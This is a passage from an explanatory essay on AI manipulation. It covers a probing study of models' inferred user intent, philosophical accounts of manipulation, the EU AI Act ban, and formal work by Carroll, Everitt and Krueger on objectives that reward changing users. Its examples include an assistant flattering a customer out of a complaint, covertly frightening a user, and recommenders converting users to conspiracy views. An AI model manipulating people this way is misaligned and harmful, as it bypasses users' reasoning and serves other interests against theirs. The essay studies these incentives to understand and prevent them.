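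Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct without knowing that this helps spread their genes. Humans understand reproduction, yet most don't try to have as many children as possible. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,700 children. Only 51% of more than 1,500 respondents said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the poll as a bit of fun, and some respondents may have said no because they distrusted the "shady superbeing" offering the deal.

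Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether learning from human writing makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts. They say in the supplement that it does, but that "this doesn't help much". Monkeys at typewriters are far likelier to produce one act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but they will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think caring about people in exactly the right way is a similarly narrow target. The barn example supports part of their argument, since it shows that many motives fit the same behaviour. But it doesn't show which of those motives training tends to produce, or how bad it would be if an AI's motives were slightly wrong.

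*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task, usually by gradient descent (adjusting the model in many small steps), is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Natural selection has no aim, whereas a breeder can choose a trait, look at the results and change course. People who bred dogs for gentleness mostly got gentle dogs. This weakens the inference from contraception to AI, but breeders, like AI developers, judge by behaviour, and no breed of dog has become more capable than its breeders. Neither analogy can replace evidence from AI systems themselves.

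### Reading intent inside a model

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for a gap between what six small open models know and how they act. In each test message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and either says they are proud of it or asks for blunt criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same words. Just before the model replied, Kwon recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to tell from it whether the person wanted recognition or criticism. At its best, the classifier was right essentially every time in all six models, even for phrasings it had not been trained on. A classifier that used only the words of the message did no better than chance.

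In a harder test, the messages only implied what the sender wanted. A sender who says a birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while one who says it is going into a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. The classifiers identified the intent with 87% to 95% accuracy, compared with 65% from the words alone. Birthdays also sound warmer than portfolios, so the classifiers could have been detecting tone. To check, Kwon trained classifiers on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. They still beat chance, but accuracy was only 63% in one model and 83% in another.

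The models did not always act on what the classifiers could detect. Kwon gave each model 60 messages from people who had indicated they wanted recognition, and counted how often its replies left out unrequested feedback.

| Model | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured after altering the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
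| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Three models often ignored the stated wish and three mostly respected it. The gap was smaller and varied more from model to model when they had to infer the wish, so the study does not show that models generally ignore the intentions they infer.

A successful classifier shows that a model's internal state contains information about the person's intent, in a form that a simple rule can extract. It does not show that the model uses this information when it responds, or that the model's goals include giving people what they came for.

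Kwon tested whether the information affected replies by pushing the model's internal state, as it wrote, in the direction that a classifier associated with a wish for recognition. The last column of the table shows the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, none of 48 random pushes of the same size had as large an effect. But the push also made these two models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it, so it did not make them better at serving people in general. Their rates of giving requested feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. In another test, with people who wanted either a sympathetic listener or a solution, random pushes worked about as well as the chosen one.

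Part of the study supports Yudkowsky's side. Classifiers could detect stated intent with 99% accuracy in versions of two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so this knowledge came from learning to predict text and did not guarantee a suitable reply later. Other results support Barnett's. Three models honoured most wishes without special help, and an explicit instruction about the person's intent raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate from 65% to 93%, though a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. A habit of offering tips is very different from a hidden goal, and none of these results test what goals a far more capable system would have.

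### The same knowledge in use

An assistant must understand Alice to help her reliably. Otherwise it can help only by luck or by following her words literally, and people often leave out what matters most. The chatbot that triggered overdraft fees by paying a bank customer's rent immediately did what he had literally asked. But suppose an assistant learns that Alice is afraid of hospitals. It can use this to find a small clinic that she will visit, or to choose the reassurance most likely to stop her from seeing a doctor at all. The fact is equally useful for either purpose, so learning it cannot determine which one the assistant pursues. That depends on how the assistant scores the outcomes and on what its training has led it to do.

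Steering Alice may even take less understanding than helping her. An assistant has to know what she responds to in order to steer her, but to meet her need it also has to know what would harm her, which she may not know herself. Tests that reward a model for predicting people's answers and choices mostly measure the understanding it would need to steer them.

In *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, Stuart Armstrong describes a case in which better prediction makes matters worse. A machine assumes that people are fully rational, which no behaviour can disprove. If such a machine looked after Ben, each improvement in its predictions would help it find videos that kept him awake longer. Under its assumption, it would be serving a preference that Ben had always had, but to anyone who knew that he wanted to sleep, it would seem to be changing him into someone easier to satisfy.

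## When influence becomes manipulation

Changing a person isn't enough to make an adviser manipulative, because every useful adviser changes people. Suppose a therapist is treating a man who is afraid of lifts. They agree that he will ride up one floor, then two, then ten, until the fear fades. A pupil is convinced she is bad at maths, so her teacher quietly gives her a run of problems she can solve, hoping she will gain confidence and try harder ones. Dana wants to complain to her phone company about a wrong €60 charge. The company's AI assistant keeps telling her how patient and reasonable she is, unlike other customers, and she lets the matter drop.

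Most people would call only the assistant manipulative, but it is hard to say why. None of the three relies much on argument, and none makes threats. The therapist and the teacher influence people's feelings, just as the assistant does with flattery.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

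The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals. Noggle compares this account with its rivals in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026).

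Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method reveals any reasons for it. On this view, a salesman can manipulate a customer even if he knows the car suits her, if he sells it by appealing to her vanity and would have done so whatever her reasons were.

| Is it manipulation? | Therapist | Teacher | Assistant |
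|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if low confidence counts as a weakness | Only if Dana does not notice the flattery |
| Faulty mental state | No | No, unless the pupil ends up overrating herself | Yes, if Dana comes to think that complaining would be petty |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if any method that worked would have done | Yes, if any method that worked would have done | Yes |

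The hidden-influence account implies that the teacher manipulates the pupil, which is doubtful. The pupil doesn't know why the problems have become easier, but she would probably be grateful if she found out. The account also wrongly excludes Dana's case if she recognises the flattery. She may know that the company wants her to drop the complaint and still find it hard to be difficult with something so pleasant. Klenk discusses a similar case, in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she still feels guilty and cancels.

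In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. But coercion normally means leaving a person only one acceptable option, and Dana could still complain. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, whether the assistant manipulated Dana depends on how alert she was, when it should depend on what the assistant did. Governments might then concentrate on teaching the public to spot tricks and leave alone the companies that use them.

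Noggle's account explains why some emotional appeals are fair. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs frighten smokers, but the fear is in proportion to the danger. The therapist brings the man's fear closer to the real risk of riding in a lift. But charm, nagging and peer pressure can work without making any mental state faulty. Dana may be right that she has been patient and still give in, only because arguing is unpleasant. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases. He now holds that manipulation induces a mistake, and that pressure does this by getting people to act against their better judgement. It is not clear that pressure always works this way.

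Secret improvements are a harder problem for Noggle's account of manipulation. Suppose a therapist secretly hypnotised a man and removed his fear. This would give him no faulty belief or emotion, so it would not count as manipulation on that account, but he could reasonably feel manipulated if he found out.

Philosophers who favour this approach also disagree about whether to judge what is faulty by the influencer's own opinion or by the truth. On the first view, a sincere fanatic never manipulates anyone, and it is unclear how to apply the account to a machine that may not have opinions. On the second, somebody has to establish whether Dana's complaint was worth pursuing before they can say whether the assistant manipulated her.

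Klenk's account best explains why the flattery was manipulative. The assistant would have flattered Dana even if the flattery revealed no reason to drop her complaint, so it manipulated her whether or not she noticed. The flattery would still have been manipulative if she had a good reason to drop the complaint, such as a refund already on its way, because compliments about her patience would not have told her about the refund.

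But Klenk's account also classes a lot of ordinary help as manipulation. Riding in lifts may well show the man that they are safe, but if the therapist chose this treatment only because it works, and would just as happily have used a pill, it counts as manipulation even though the man asked for it. Klenk accepts a similar result for parents who get small children to do things by whatever means succeed. He doesn't define manipulation as wrong, and suspects that it is often permissible. This is consistent, but his account then needs a separate theory of acceptable influence to distinguish the therapist from the assistant.

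Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify why an influence seems manipulative, and then ask whether that feature is objectionable. In these three cases, what seems to matter most is whether the person would have agreed to the influence and whose interests it served. The man agreed to his treatment, and the pupil would probably have agreed to hers, but Dana would hardly have agreed to be flattered into paying €60. The therapist and the teacher were also pursuing something the other person wanted or needed, while the flattery served the company.

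### Managing people instead of reasoning with them

These features relate to Immanuel Kant's idea of respect, which holds that one must never treat humanity merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the trip for her own reasons. A manipulator doesn't seek that kind of agreement. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers" and do not care whether they justify anything, so a bad reason that works is as useful to them as a good one.

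Massimo Renzo gives a more exact version of the Kantian complaint, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his version, a manipulator uses the other person's ability to act on reasons for the manipulator's own purposes, rather than disabling it. The company's plan depends on Dana thinking the matter over and deciding for herself to let it go.

Sarah Buss is less troubled by manipulation. She points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. A defender of Kant can reply that people often welcome a lover's attempts to charm them, and that a choice based on false beliefs is a poor sort of choice. But Buss's examples show that respect cannot require people to deal with each other only through unemotional argument.

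P. F. Strawson described the attitude behind this way of treating people in his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). In ordinary relationships, people argue, feel grateful and resent each other's bad behaviour. Someone who takes what Strawson called the objective attitude instead sees a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". You can talk to a person while taking this attitude, and even negotiate with them, but you cannot reason with them. Strawson did not think the attitude was always wrong. Psychoanalysts and the parents of young children, he wrote, have to take it some of the time, but they are trying to make it unnecessary.

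This helps explain the therapist and the teacher. The therapist treats the man's fear as something to cure, but discusses the plan with him as an equal, and the treatment leaves him better able to go where he likes. An assistant that maximises a score by adjusting someone's moods fits Strawson's description more closely than any human manager does. It may have no attitudes at all, but it is still managing the person, who may believe that somebody is reasoning with her.

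Isaiah Berlin worried about people with good intentions. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he said that to manipulate people towards goals that the social reformer sees, but they may not, is "to deny their human essence". A reformer might admit to forcing people to do something for their own good because they are too blind to see it, and Berlin allowed that this might occasionally benefit them. But he thought it extremely dangerous for the reformer to claim that he is not forcing them at all because their "real" selves already want it, since this lets him ignore whatever people actually say.

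A machine that serves informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully, could easily dismiss objections on a large scale. It could treat each one as a mistake that the person's better-informed self would not have made.

### Being right about the need

Suppose Alice's first assistant soothed her into eating badly, and she is now seriously ill and no longer wants to hear about her diet. A new assistant correctly predicts that she will eat properly again if it frightens her. So it slips true stories about patients like her into her news late at night, when she is most anxious, without telling her why. She changes her diet and lives longer.

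This is hard to object to on Noggle's account, because the stories are true and her fear fits the danger. But the influence is hidden, and the assistant chose the stories and their timing for their effect. It was right about what she needed, but she might still be angry to learn how it had changed her mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would say that the friend did the right thing overall, but that an honest way of doing it would have been better. On this view, there is always a reason against manipulation, though other reasons can outweigh it. Harm cannot be the only objection, because Tonya came to no harm. Renzo's explanation is that the friend makes her happiness his goal but does not treat her as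 free to choose whether and how to pursue her own goals.

Alice's case is weaker than Tonya's because Alice has stopped wanting what the assistant is steering her towards, whereas Tonya had recently made up her own mind. But it is stronger in another respect, because Alice once asked for help with her diet. That request might justify openly refusing to order fast food, but it hardly justifies secretly frightening her at night.

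An honest assistant would tell her that her illness is getting worse, explain what it recommends and let her decide. She might refuse and die sooner, and anyone who rejects covert help has to accept that harm in some cases.

Even if respect didn't matter, openness would have a practical benefit. Suppose a system judges people's needs correctly 95% of the time and secretly steers a million people. It pushes 50,000 of them the wrong way, and they can't correct it because they don't know it is doing anything. If it gave the same advice openly, some of them would object, and their objections would be evidence of its mistakes. A friend who knows Tonya well needs this check much less than a machine that has inferred someone's needs from her messages.

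The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended a milder kind of paternalism called nudging, which means arranging people's options so that they tend to choose better, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and a government can register everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation instead of that 10% die, which seems to make patients more likely to agree to the surgery.

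Defenders of nudges point out that some influence is unavoidable. Something has to be at eye level, and a surgeon quoting two figures has to mention one of them first. They argue that if the arrangement will affect people anyway, it might as well benefit them.

One reply compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers inevitably bump into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, sees a rival for the same job standing by the door and deliberately bumps the rival out just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him, just as the fact that some influence is inevitable doesn't justify using it on purpose.

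The reply defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that nudges are wrong. Jones harmed his rival, while the cafeteria manager is trying to help, and customers who want cake can still take it. A nudge therefore has to be justified by its purpose and by how easily people can notice and resist it. Thaler and Sunstein themselves propose that governments use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

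That test works reasonably well for a cafeteria shelf, which looks the same to everybody. But an AI assistant can present each choice differently to each person, and change the presentation from hour to hour. Carroll and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that companies which personalise their marketing may create so many versions that they cannot monitor them all or recover them later. The test requires someone to defend the nudge in public, which is impossible if nobody knows it happened.

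### Machines without clear intentions

A human manipulator usually wants something from the victim. It is less clear whether a program is manipulating people when it tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones that stop them complaining.

 

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes two options when an AI system has no intention to manipulate: one can look for that intention in the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or ask whether somebody should have foreseen the effect. Klenk's account can apply without an intention, because a program that selects messages only for their results ignores whether they reveal reasons.

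Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts, each of which researchers can try to measure in a machine:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
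- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

An incentive to manipulate is not itself manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. An incentive is not necessary either, since a language model can pick up manipulative phrases from novels. Requiring intent is meant to separate accidents from patterns of behavior. If the phone company's assistant flattered Dana once while trying out replies at random, it would be odd to say that it had set out to manipulate her.

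"Intent" in this sense doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it does not excuse the designers. One possible test is to change which tactics work and see whether the system changes its behaviour to match. Suppose the company retrains the assistant on customers who complain more when it flatters them. If the assistant switches to making customers feel guilty, its behaviour is apparently aimed at ending complaints. If it keeps flattering them, the flattery may just be a habit of style. Researchers have not agreed on how much planning counts as intent, and a system's plans are difficult to inspect if it doesn't state them.

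Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand how it works. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) apply the analysis to European law and warn that covertness is only a rough guide to manipulation, because guilt trips can work openly.

Judging whether a system has harmed people requires comparing them with how they would have changed without it. Comparing them with how they were before would count a news service as harmful whenever it informed its readers. But for a social media feed, "without it" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Each choice gives a different answer, and people with different politics will disagree about which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence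 as manipulation. Under that definition, a maths tutor would manipulate students whenever it chose exercises to change what they believe, even though that is its purpose.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. If Dana sees through the flattery and complains anyway, there is process harm but no outcome harm. The same is true of Alice if she lives longer because the assistant secretly frightened her. Honest advice that turns out badly is the reverse, since it leaves someone worse off without bypassing their reasoning.

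The distinction between a model's behavior and its effects on people is useful to developers because they can observe only the behavior before release. They cannot safely use one as a measure of the other, however, because in DeepMind's experiments the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Its main ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

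1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

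A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Under the guidelines, the law can cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as when a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The influence also does not have to be hidden, if people who notice it still cannot resist it. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

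The act's preamble also protects lawful psychological treatment (Recital 29), for example where the patient has explicitly consented, so an AI version of the lift therapy should be allowed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines also allow persuasion that appeals to reason and emotions but is open about the system's aims and how it works.

The manipulation ban is still in force. An amending law of July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, both concerning AI-generated sexual images and starting on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

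The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. Dana's loss of €60 would probably not be enough, even if the company had designed the flattery to cheat her. Small harms can add up, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of years lost to mindless scrolling, but a regulator would have to link that loss to particular techniques. The ban would be more likely to cover Alice's first assistant, because soothing her put her health at risk. It probably wouldn't cover the assistant that secretly frightened her back onto her diet, since she ended up healthier.

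## Why an objective can reward changing the person

An objective meant only to satisfy people can still reward a system for changing them. Alice's first assistant soothed her because its training rewarded her later satisfaction, and a calmer Alice was easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out which objectives reward such changes, and when.

### A model in which values can change

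Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. The version by Carroll and colleagues, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, replaces that function with the family of reward functions already described for Alice. It has five parts:

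- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a
- R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give this step if she were in cognitive state θ

The last part lets a person judge events that happen while she is in a different state. For example, when Alice is worried, she could judge the burgers she enjoys once soothed.

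A system influences someone only if she changes in a way she would not have without it. The model therefore includes an action that does nothing and a baseline policy that always takes it. A policy influences the person if her cognitive states develop differently, or with different probabilities, than they would under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. If even one of the best policies matches the baseline, there is no influence incentive, because a system could get the top score without influencing her.

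This baseline is as hard to define for a social media feed as it is when judging harm. Carroll and colleagues still find it useful for theory, and they suggest extra caution wherever nobody can specify it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy material or do nothing. If it shows him the material, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it then does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

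| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob holds at that moment. He starts with his original values, so the first piece of conspiracy material scores −100. Every later piece scores +100, because by then he likes it. Over H steps, the totals are

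Doing nothing = 10H

Converting Bob = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

With a horizon of one step, doing nothing yields a reward of 10, while converting Bob yields −100. With two steps, doing nothing is still better, by 20 to 0. With three steps, doing nothing yields 30, but converting Bob yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting him is also best at every longer horizon, and the system should start immediately because waiting leaves fewer steps worth +100.

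The objective adds up Bob's own scores. It contains no preference for conspiracy theories, but the system can raise the total by changing how Bob scores things.

Even if a single reward function treats Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, someone must still decide how that state affects the reward. If the function scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step, it is the same as real-time reward, and the system converts him just as before.

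Original Bob would give three steps of doing nothing a total score of 30 and three steps of conspiracy material −300. Converted Bob would give doing nothing −300 and the conspiracy material 300. No policy is best by both sets of values, so the developers have to choose which Bob's scores to use.

### Letting one self be the judge

Developers could score every step by the values Bob has at the beginning (initial reward) or by the values he has at the end (final reward).

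| Objective | Doing nothing for 1 step | Converting Bob for 1 step | Doing nothing for 3 steps | Converting Bob for 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 | −100 | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | 10 | −100 | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | 10 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Initial reward protects Bob in this case, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his values. The best policy under this objective is then to keep showing him conspiracy material, and to convert him again if he somehow returns to his old views and objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's values while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It might go on encouraging those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him about his values again later may not help, because the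 chatbot has been keeping them in place.

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the person whose values it uses. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was living as a poet, he would dislike it and score every step at −10. Initial reward does not count those later scores, so the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

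In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which his original self scores at 0, up from −1 for drinking one. His new, anxious self scores the same situation at −5. The example is rather contrived, but it shows how a system can achieve exactly what someone wanted and leave him less satisfied than before.

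Using final reward is sensible in one respect, since people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. However, it ignores how their earlier selves would judge it. The table shows that converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the Bob who scores that step is already a conspiracy theorist. This objective can justify almost any influence that leaves the person pleased with it.

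Carroll and colleagues go on to examine five other objectives meant to avoid these problems, and find drawbacks in each.

### How closely real training matches

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Their reward is usually clicks or other engagement, and each click reflects what the user wants at the time, including any tastes the recommender has given her. A chatbot would be much the same if users rated each reply when they received it and its training maximised the total rating.

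Optimizing initial reward is like using a reward model learned beforehand to train a system over long simulated conversations. The reward model stays fixed, however much the simulated person changes.

Which objective ordinary RLHF resembles depends partly on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, it resembles final reward. The rater judges an answer after reading it, and by then flattery, an authoritative tone or a missing fact may have affected her judgement. But if the whole answer is one step, the same training optimizes only one step ahead, which resembles a different objective called myopic reward.

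It also depends on idealised assumptions. For final reward, it assumes that raters start every comparison in the same cognitive state. More generally, the system must have enough information to tell what state a person is in, and different people must change in the same ways. Real reward models blend the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a blend would happen to strike the right balance between a person's earlier and later values, so they think the idealised version probably makes current methods look better than they are.

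The training creates a direct incentive to influence the rater, who is often not the eventual user. Tactics that influence the rater may or may not work on users.

### How far ahead a system looks

Researchers had disagreed about the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps a system counts when it chooses an action. Some argued for short horizons, so that a system gains nothing from changing people for the sake of later reward. Others found incentives to influence people even with a horizon of one step, or found that a longer horizon removed some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

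Training a system on more conversations at a time makes more kinds of influence possible. If winning someone's trust takes 20 conversations, a system trained on 10 at a time cannot learn what it could do with that trust.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to increase the reward, as it does with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem for real-time reward and a person with two possible cognitive states, original and changed. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every action has a certain outcome, and that only a particular action in a particular situation changes the person, permanently. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person than it can without doing so, then every best policy changes the person at any sufficiently long horizon.

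The proof relies on a fixed limit to how much reward the system loses by changing the person. The system may lose some reward during the limited number of steps it needs to reach the situation where it can act. After that, its advantage keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds the loss.

The theorem does not quite cover Bob, since he returns to his old views when the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, the system would lose 110 points on the first step (−100 instead of +10) and gain 90 on every later step. Even if converted Bob scored the material at only 10.1, a gain of 0.1 per later step, converting him would still produce a higher total score over any horizon above 1,101 steps. A feed showing him 200 posts a day would pass that point in six days.

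The theorem applies only if the changed person gives more reward on average in the long run than the original one. It also doesn't give developers a safe horizon length in advance, because that depends on how much reward is lost while changing the person and how much is gained afterward.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a shorter one leaves out. Clickbait gets more clicks today, but it disappoints users, who then trust the recommender less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary news earns 3 points per visit and clickbait earns 5, but that after one piece of clickbait, any later post earns only 1. A system with a horizon of one visit chooses clickbait. A system with a horizon of two visits shows news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while starting with clickbait earns 5 + 1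 = 6.

If the system planned only once, for two visits, it would still show clickbait on the second. But if it makes a new two-visit plan at every visit, it always shows news, because there is always another visit to protect. In this case, planning further ahead makes the system treat its users better. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, with success.

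A longer horizon could also let a recommender discover ways to make people addicted to it, which may take many visits to work. Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence can therefore make another kind worthwhile. It is unclear whether real recommenders have found such strategies.

As the horizon gets longer, a single kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being so. In one artificial example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with each reward one point lower than the last. At a horizon of five steps, influence earns 4 in total and doing nothing earns 5. At six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead through fifteen. At sixteen, it falls behind again, by 15 to 16. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive to influence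 the person, and could easily miss the incentive at every horizon in between.

A system's true horizon can also be longer than it looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long a viewer would watch during a session. A session's length also depends on the videos that come later, so this choice involves more than the one step it seems to. Carroll and colleagues show that if a platform repeatedly collects data with its latest system and retrains its predictions on that data, its choices can approach those of a system that plans the whole session. The argument assumes accurate predictions and a stable audience, and real platforms also filter and reorder recommendations to add variety.

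### Tracing the path to the reward

Everitt and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether changing a person is a means for a system to earn its reward. Their causal influence diagrams use arrows to show what directly affects what. In one diagram, the arrows run from a recommender's posts to a user's opinions, and from those opinions to her clicks.

To test for an incentive, they imagine that the system shows a user the post it would normally show, but that she has the opinions some other post would have given her. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the system's effect on her opinions matters to its reward. When that is true of every best policy, they say the system has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions.

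They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the user's opinions and on to the reward. A user's original opinions also affect her clicks, but the system has no such incentive over those opinions because they precede its decision. Developers can use this test before they build anything, without knowing how strong the effects are. The test therefore can't show how strong an incentive is, and it gives the wrong answer if they draw the wrong arrows.

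The test also suggests how to remove the incentive. The system could be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, rather than for actual clicks. Changing her opinions would then no longer affect the score. But the predictions must reflect her original tastes. If the separate model was trained on people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions could include the effects of that change.

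Derek's case shows that an objective can lead an assistant to change someone's values even when the change is not a means to reward. His assistant scores everything by his initial values, so it earns nothing directly by changing them. It earns reward when he lives as a poet, and living that way changes his values. Everitt and colleagues' definition treats the change as a side effect. The broader definition by Carroll and colleagues counts it as an influence incentive, because every best policy produces the change.

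An even simpler example is a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on people, yet its actions may change them. "Incentive" is an odd word for this, since the system gains nothing from the change. But the broader definition is more useful in practice to anyone who wants to know whether people will be changed. Some researchers expect side effects to be milder than influence that earns reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' own work does not seem to meet the condition that would make side effects safe to ignore.

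### Profiting from change without being told to

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms find such strategies. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

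Such changes can be good. A working collision warning makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it warns about. Krueger and colleagues object only when a system improves its score in a way its designers did not intend.

An incentive has three possible stages. It is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learning algorithm if the algorithm would tend to learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and the system acts as though the incentive did not exist.

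In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it defects, it gains half a point immediately but loses a whole point on the next step. A program that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect.

With ordinary training, it nearly always did. They then added an outer layer called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. When the population was large, the programs often learned to cooperate, probably because copies that had cooperated on the previous step were getting more reward when the outer layer compared them, so they tended to survive. The reward was the same as before, and each program's own training still ignored the future. Q-learning,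 a standard algorithm, also failed the test in three of five runs without any outer layer, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increases their interest in its topic. Users visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. The outer layer selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. This made the recommenders accurate sooner, but also made their users' interests change faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, recommenders with the outer layer had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones without it.

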